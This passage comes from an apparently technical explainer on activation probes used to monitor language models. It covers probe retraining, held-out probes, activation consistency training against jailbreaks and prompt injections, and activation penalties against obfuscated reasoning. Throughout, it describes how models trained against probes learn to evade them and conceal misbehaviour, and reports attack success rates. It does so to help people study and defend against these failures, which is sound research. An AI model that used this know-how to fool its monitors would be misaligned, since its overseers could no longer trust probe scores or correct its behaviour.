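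Retraining can still be worthwhile if the operator retrains the probe faster than attackers find new ways past it. Suppose attackers need a week to get past each updated probe. If the operator takes two weeks to notice and retrain, the probe is vulnerable for two weeks out of every three, compared with one day in eight if the operator takes one day. Real attackers may also need longer than those in the 70-round experiment, who had more control over the model's inputs than someone typing a prompt has.

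### Updating the probe while the model trains

When developers train a model against a probe, they can update the probe after every change to the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this with a loss that averages

max(0, 1 + z)

over the tokens of the model's responses, where z is the probe's score and a positive score indicates harm or dishonesty. The loss reaches zero only when every token scores −1 or lower. A KL term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original's. After each update to the model, the researchers train the probe a little further on the same labelled texts as before, using the activations that the current model produces for them.

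One way to update the probe is to run the original labelled texts through the changed model and retrain the probe on the new activations. This needs no new labels, and it corrects for changes in how the model represents those texts. But it adds no new kinds of text, so the updated probe can still miss misbehaviour expressed in unfamiliar wording.

The paper also applied the method to honesty in Qwen3-14B, a model that could write a reasoning trace before answering. The test measured whether the model's answers under pressure contradicted beliefs it had stated elsewhere. Training against continuously updated deception probes made the model more honest while preserving its general abilities. A new probe trained on the resulting model reached an AUROC comparable to that of a probe on the original model.

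This result is encouraging because the training method calculated gradients through the probe and could change the activations directly. But AUROC can stay similar while recall falls at strict thresholds, and the fresh probe was trained on labelled examples. The result shows that someone with suitable examples can still read the property, but it doesn't show that a low score from the probe used in training is trustworthy.

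### Why a held-out probe gives better evidence

A probe used in training stops being independent evidence because training selects for behaviour that the probe scores low. Suppose a model produces 100 bad and 100 harmless traces, and the probe misses 10 of the bad ones and flags one harmless one. Of the 109 unflagged traces, 9% are bad. If training then teaches the model to evade the probe, so that the probe misses 95 of the 100 bad traces, 49% of unflagged traces are bad. Since 50% of all traces are bad, a low score is now almost no evidence that a trace is harmless.

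A held-out probe avoids this only if it never influences the model, so developers can't include it in the reward or use it to choose training examples, settings or the version they release. Once they use it in any of these ways, it counts as a training probe and they need a new one. They could prepare several in advance and hide the scores from the people who adjust the training.

Comparing the two probes during training can reveal concealment. The table uses made-up numbers to show the share of traces each probe flags when its threshold is set to flag few harmless traces.

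| Training step | Training probe | Held-out probe if the model improves | Held-out probe if the model conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 25% | 26% | 36% |
| 200 | 10% | 12% | 35% |
| 300 | 2% | 3% | 34% |

If the model really misbehaves less, both probes flag less, but if it learns to evade only the training probe, the gap between the two probes grows. Here the gap grew to 32 percentage points.

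Comparing the training probe with a held-out probe doesn't reveal evasion if the two share a weakness, because a model that evades both produces the same results as a model that has improved. On the model that Gupta and Jenner trained against a mean-pooled probe, a second mean-pooled probe would have shown little or no gap, but a max-pooled one would have exposed the evasion. A held-out probe should therefore combine tokens differently from the training probe, and preferably also use a different layer and different training data. Someone still has to read a sample of the traces that both probes pass.

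*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares probes used in training, held-out probes and retrained probes on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. One run used a mean-pooled linear probe to select the least and most toxic reply to each prompt, a second used the average of ten such probes, and a third used a text classifier. DPO then trained the model to prefer the less toxic reply in each pair. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

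| Who picked the replies | Toxic replies afterwards | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The training probes still worked, and the held-out probes showed no sign of concealment. But Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that DPO puts less pressure on a probe than reinforcement learning does. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and warn that their results are noisy.

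The run with the text classifier is a useful control because no probe influenced its training. The held-out probes were still least accurate in that run, so a drop in a held-out probe's accuracy is not enough to show evasion.

Retraining did not help in that run, possibly because the model had become less toxic. If the retrained probes were trained on 500 replies, as the original ones were, about 55 would have been toxic, compared with about 115 from the original model. Retraining gets harder as misbehaviour becomes rarer, so operators should keep their old examples of it and run them through the new model.

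Wehner and Fritz also trained the model on toxic comments with a penalty that passed gradients through the probe. Compared with training without the penalty, AUROC fell by 0.016 to 0.032 for the training probes and by 0.010 to 0.014 for the held-out probes. The penalty lowered the share of toxic replies only from 38% to 35%.

### Activation consistency training

Developers can train the model to represent a disguised request the same way as a plain one, instead of training new probes to detect disguised requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced activation consistency training (ACT) for this purpose. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied it to five reasoning models.

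The method uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt makes a request plainly, and the wrapped prompt contains the same request in a misleading form. For prompt injection, the clean prompt is an ordinary task and the wrapped one adds a planted instruction. The loss is

L = average over pairs of Σₗ Σₜ ‖h(wrapped)ₗ,ₜ − h₀(clean)ₗ,ₜ‖²

- h(wrapped)ₗ,ₜ is the activation at layer l and token t when the model in training reads the wrapped prompt.
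- h₀(clean)ₗ,ₜ is the activation at the matching position when a frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt. Training treats it as a fixed target.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors. For the vectors (0.3, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.2), it is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.
- Σₗ adds up the distances over all layers.
- Σₜ adds them up over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. There are usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn and reasoning.

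A second term, λ × L(benign), applies the same loss to ordinary requests, with the clean prompt on both sides. This term discourages changes in how the model handles those requests.

The target comes from the original model, so training also preserves the faults that model shows on clean prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) averages the loss over layers and multiplies it by 0.0001 to keep large activations from causing numerical errors.

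Shah and colleagues compared ACT with training on outputs, which teaches the model to answer the wrapped prompt as it would answer the clean one. They then trained a separate attacker against each version of each model. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: ACT | Jailbreaks: output training | Injections: original | Injections: ACT | Injections: output training |
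|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 37% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 96% | 59% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 100% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88% | 33% | 57% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 91% | 50% | 43% |

ACT worked much better against jailbreaks, which try to get a model to comply with a harmful request, than against planted instructions. But the models trained against jailbreaks lost more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with ACT (2.7 to 7.9 percentage points) than with output training (0.4 to 2.4).

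When the researchers replaced the reasoning trace with one that already agreed to the harmful request, the ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time. This suggests that the activations before the trace largely determine the refusal.

None of these experiments tested a monitoring probe, with or without pressure on it. The attackers tried to change the model's answers, not a probe's score. In principle, ACT should help a probe that looks for harmful requests at the end of the prompt, because it brings the activations for disguised requests closer to those for plain ones. Irpan and colleagues found that output training moves them further apart, as Shah and colleagues report.

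However, a probe that looks for planted instructions might lose the signal it needs if it reads the end of the prompt, because ACT trains the activations there to match those of a clean prompt. This loss would matter mainly when the model follows the planted instruction, and many attacks of this kind still succeeded.

ACT also does little directly for misbehaviour that begins during reasoning. Its loss covers only a few tokens before or at the start of the trace and needs a clean counterpart for every bad case. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that activation-level methods failed to reduce frustrated behaviour, and attributes this to the behaviour not fitting prompt pairs that differ only by a short wrapper. A decision to cheat halfway through a coding task may also lack an obvious clean counterpart.

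### Limiting changes in activations during reinforcement learning

Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, built a limit on activations into the reinforcement learning of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They measured how well GPT-4o could tell whether a trace met standards for safety and openness to checking. Their score multiplies GPT-4o's accuracy on traces that meet the standards by its accuracy on those that don't, so guessing gives 0.25 and perfect monitoring gives 1.

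On a safety task, 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's reward from 0.617 to 0.852 but lowered its monitoring score from 0.648 to 0.394. The traces contained more stock phrases and less evidence from the image, and the model's activations for these two kinds of text became harder to tell apart.

To measure this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few active components out of thousands. They selected 20 components associated with stock phrases at each of three layers and added this penalty to the training loss:

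Σᵢ max(0, aᵢ − aᵢ⁰)²

Here aᵢ is the strength of component i in the current model, and aᵢ⁰ is its strength in the model before reinforcement learning. A component that starts at 0.5 adds 0.09 to the penalty if it rises to 0.8 and nothing if it falls to 0.3. The full method, called TAME, also has the model retry poor answers with advice to cite visual details, and trains it on the retries that earn more reward, though the reward does not measure the quality of the trace.

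TAME raised the monitoring score on the safety task to 0.561, compared with 0.483 for the activation penalty alone and 0.478 for the retries alone. Combining the retries with a penalty on randomly chosen components gave 0.484, so the choice of components mattered. Human judges also found the traces easier to assess, and their score rose from 0.356 to 0.636.

The comparison with ordinary training favours TAME less than it appears to. The researchers stopped TAME after about 100 steps because its reward had levelled off, but ran ordinary training for 200. After about 80 steps, ordinary training had a monitoring score of 0.685, higher than TAME's final score. Stopping ordinary training early might therefore have kept the traces just as readable, though possibly with less reward.

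TAME also partly restored the separation between activations for stock phrases and for visual evidence, closing about 60% of the gap to the original model. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the measurement used the same sparse autoencoder as the training penalty. A second autoencoder that never influenced training would be a better check, just as a held-out probe is.

Mao and colleagues used monitors that read text, so they did not test an activation probe under training or adversarial pressure. They also leave testing models trained to evade monitors to future work.
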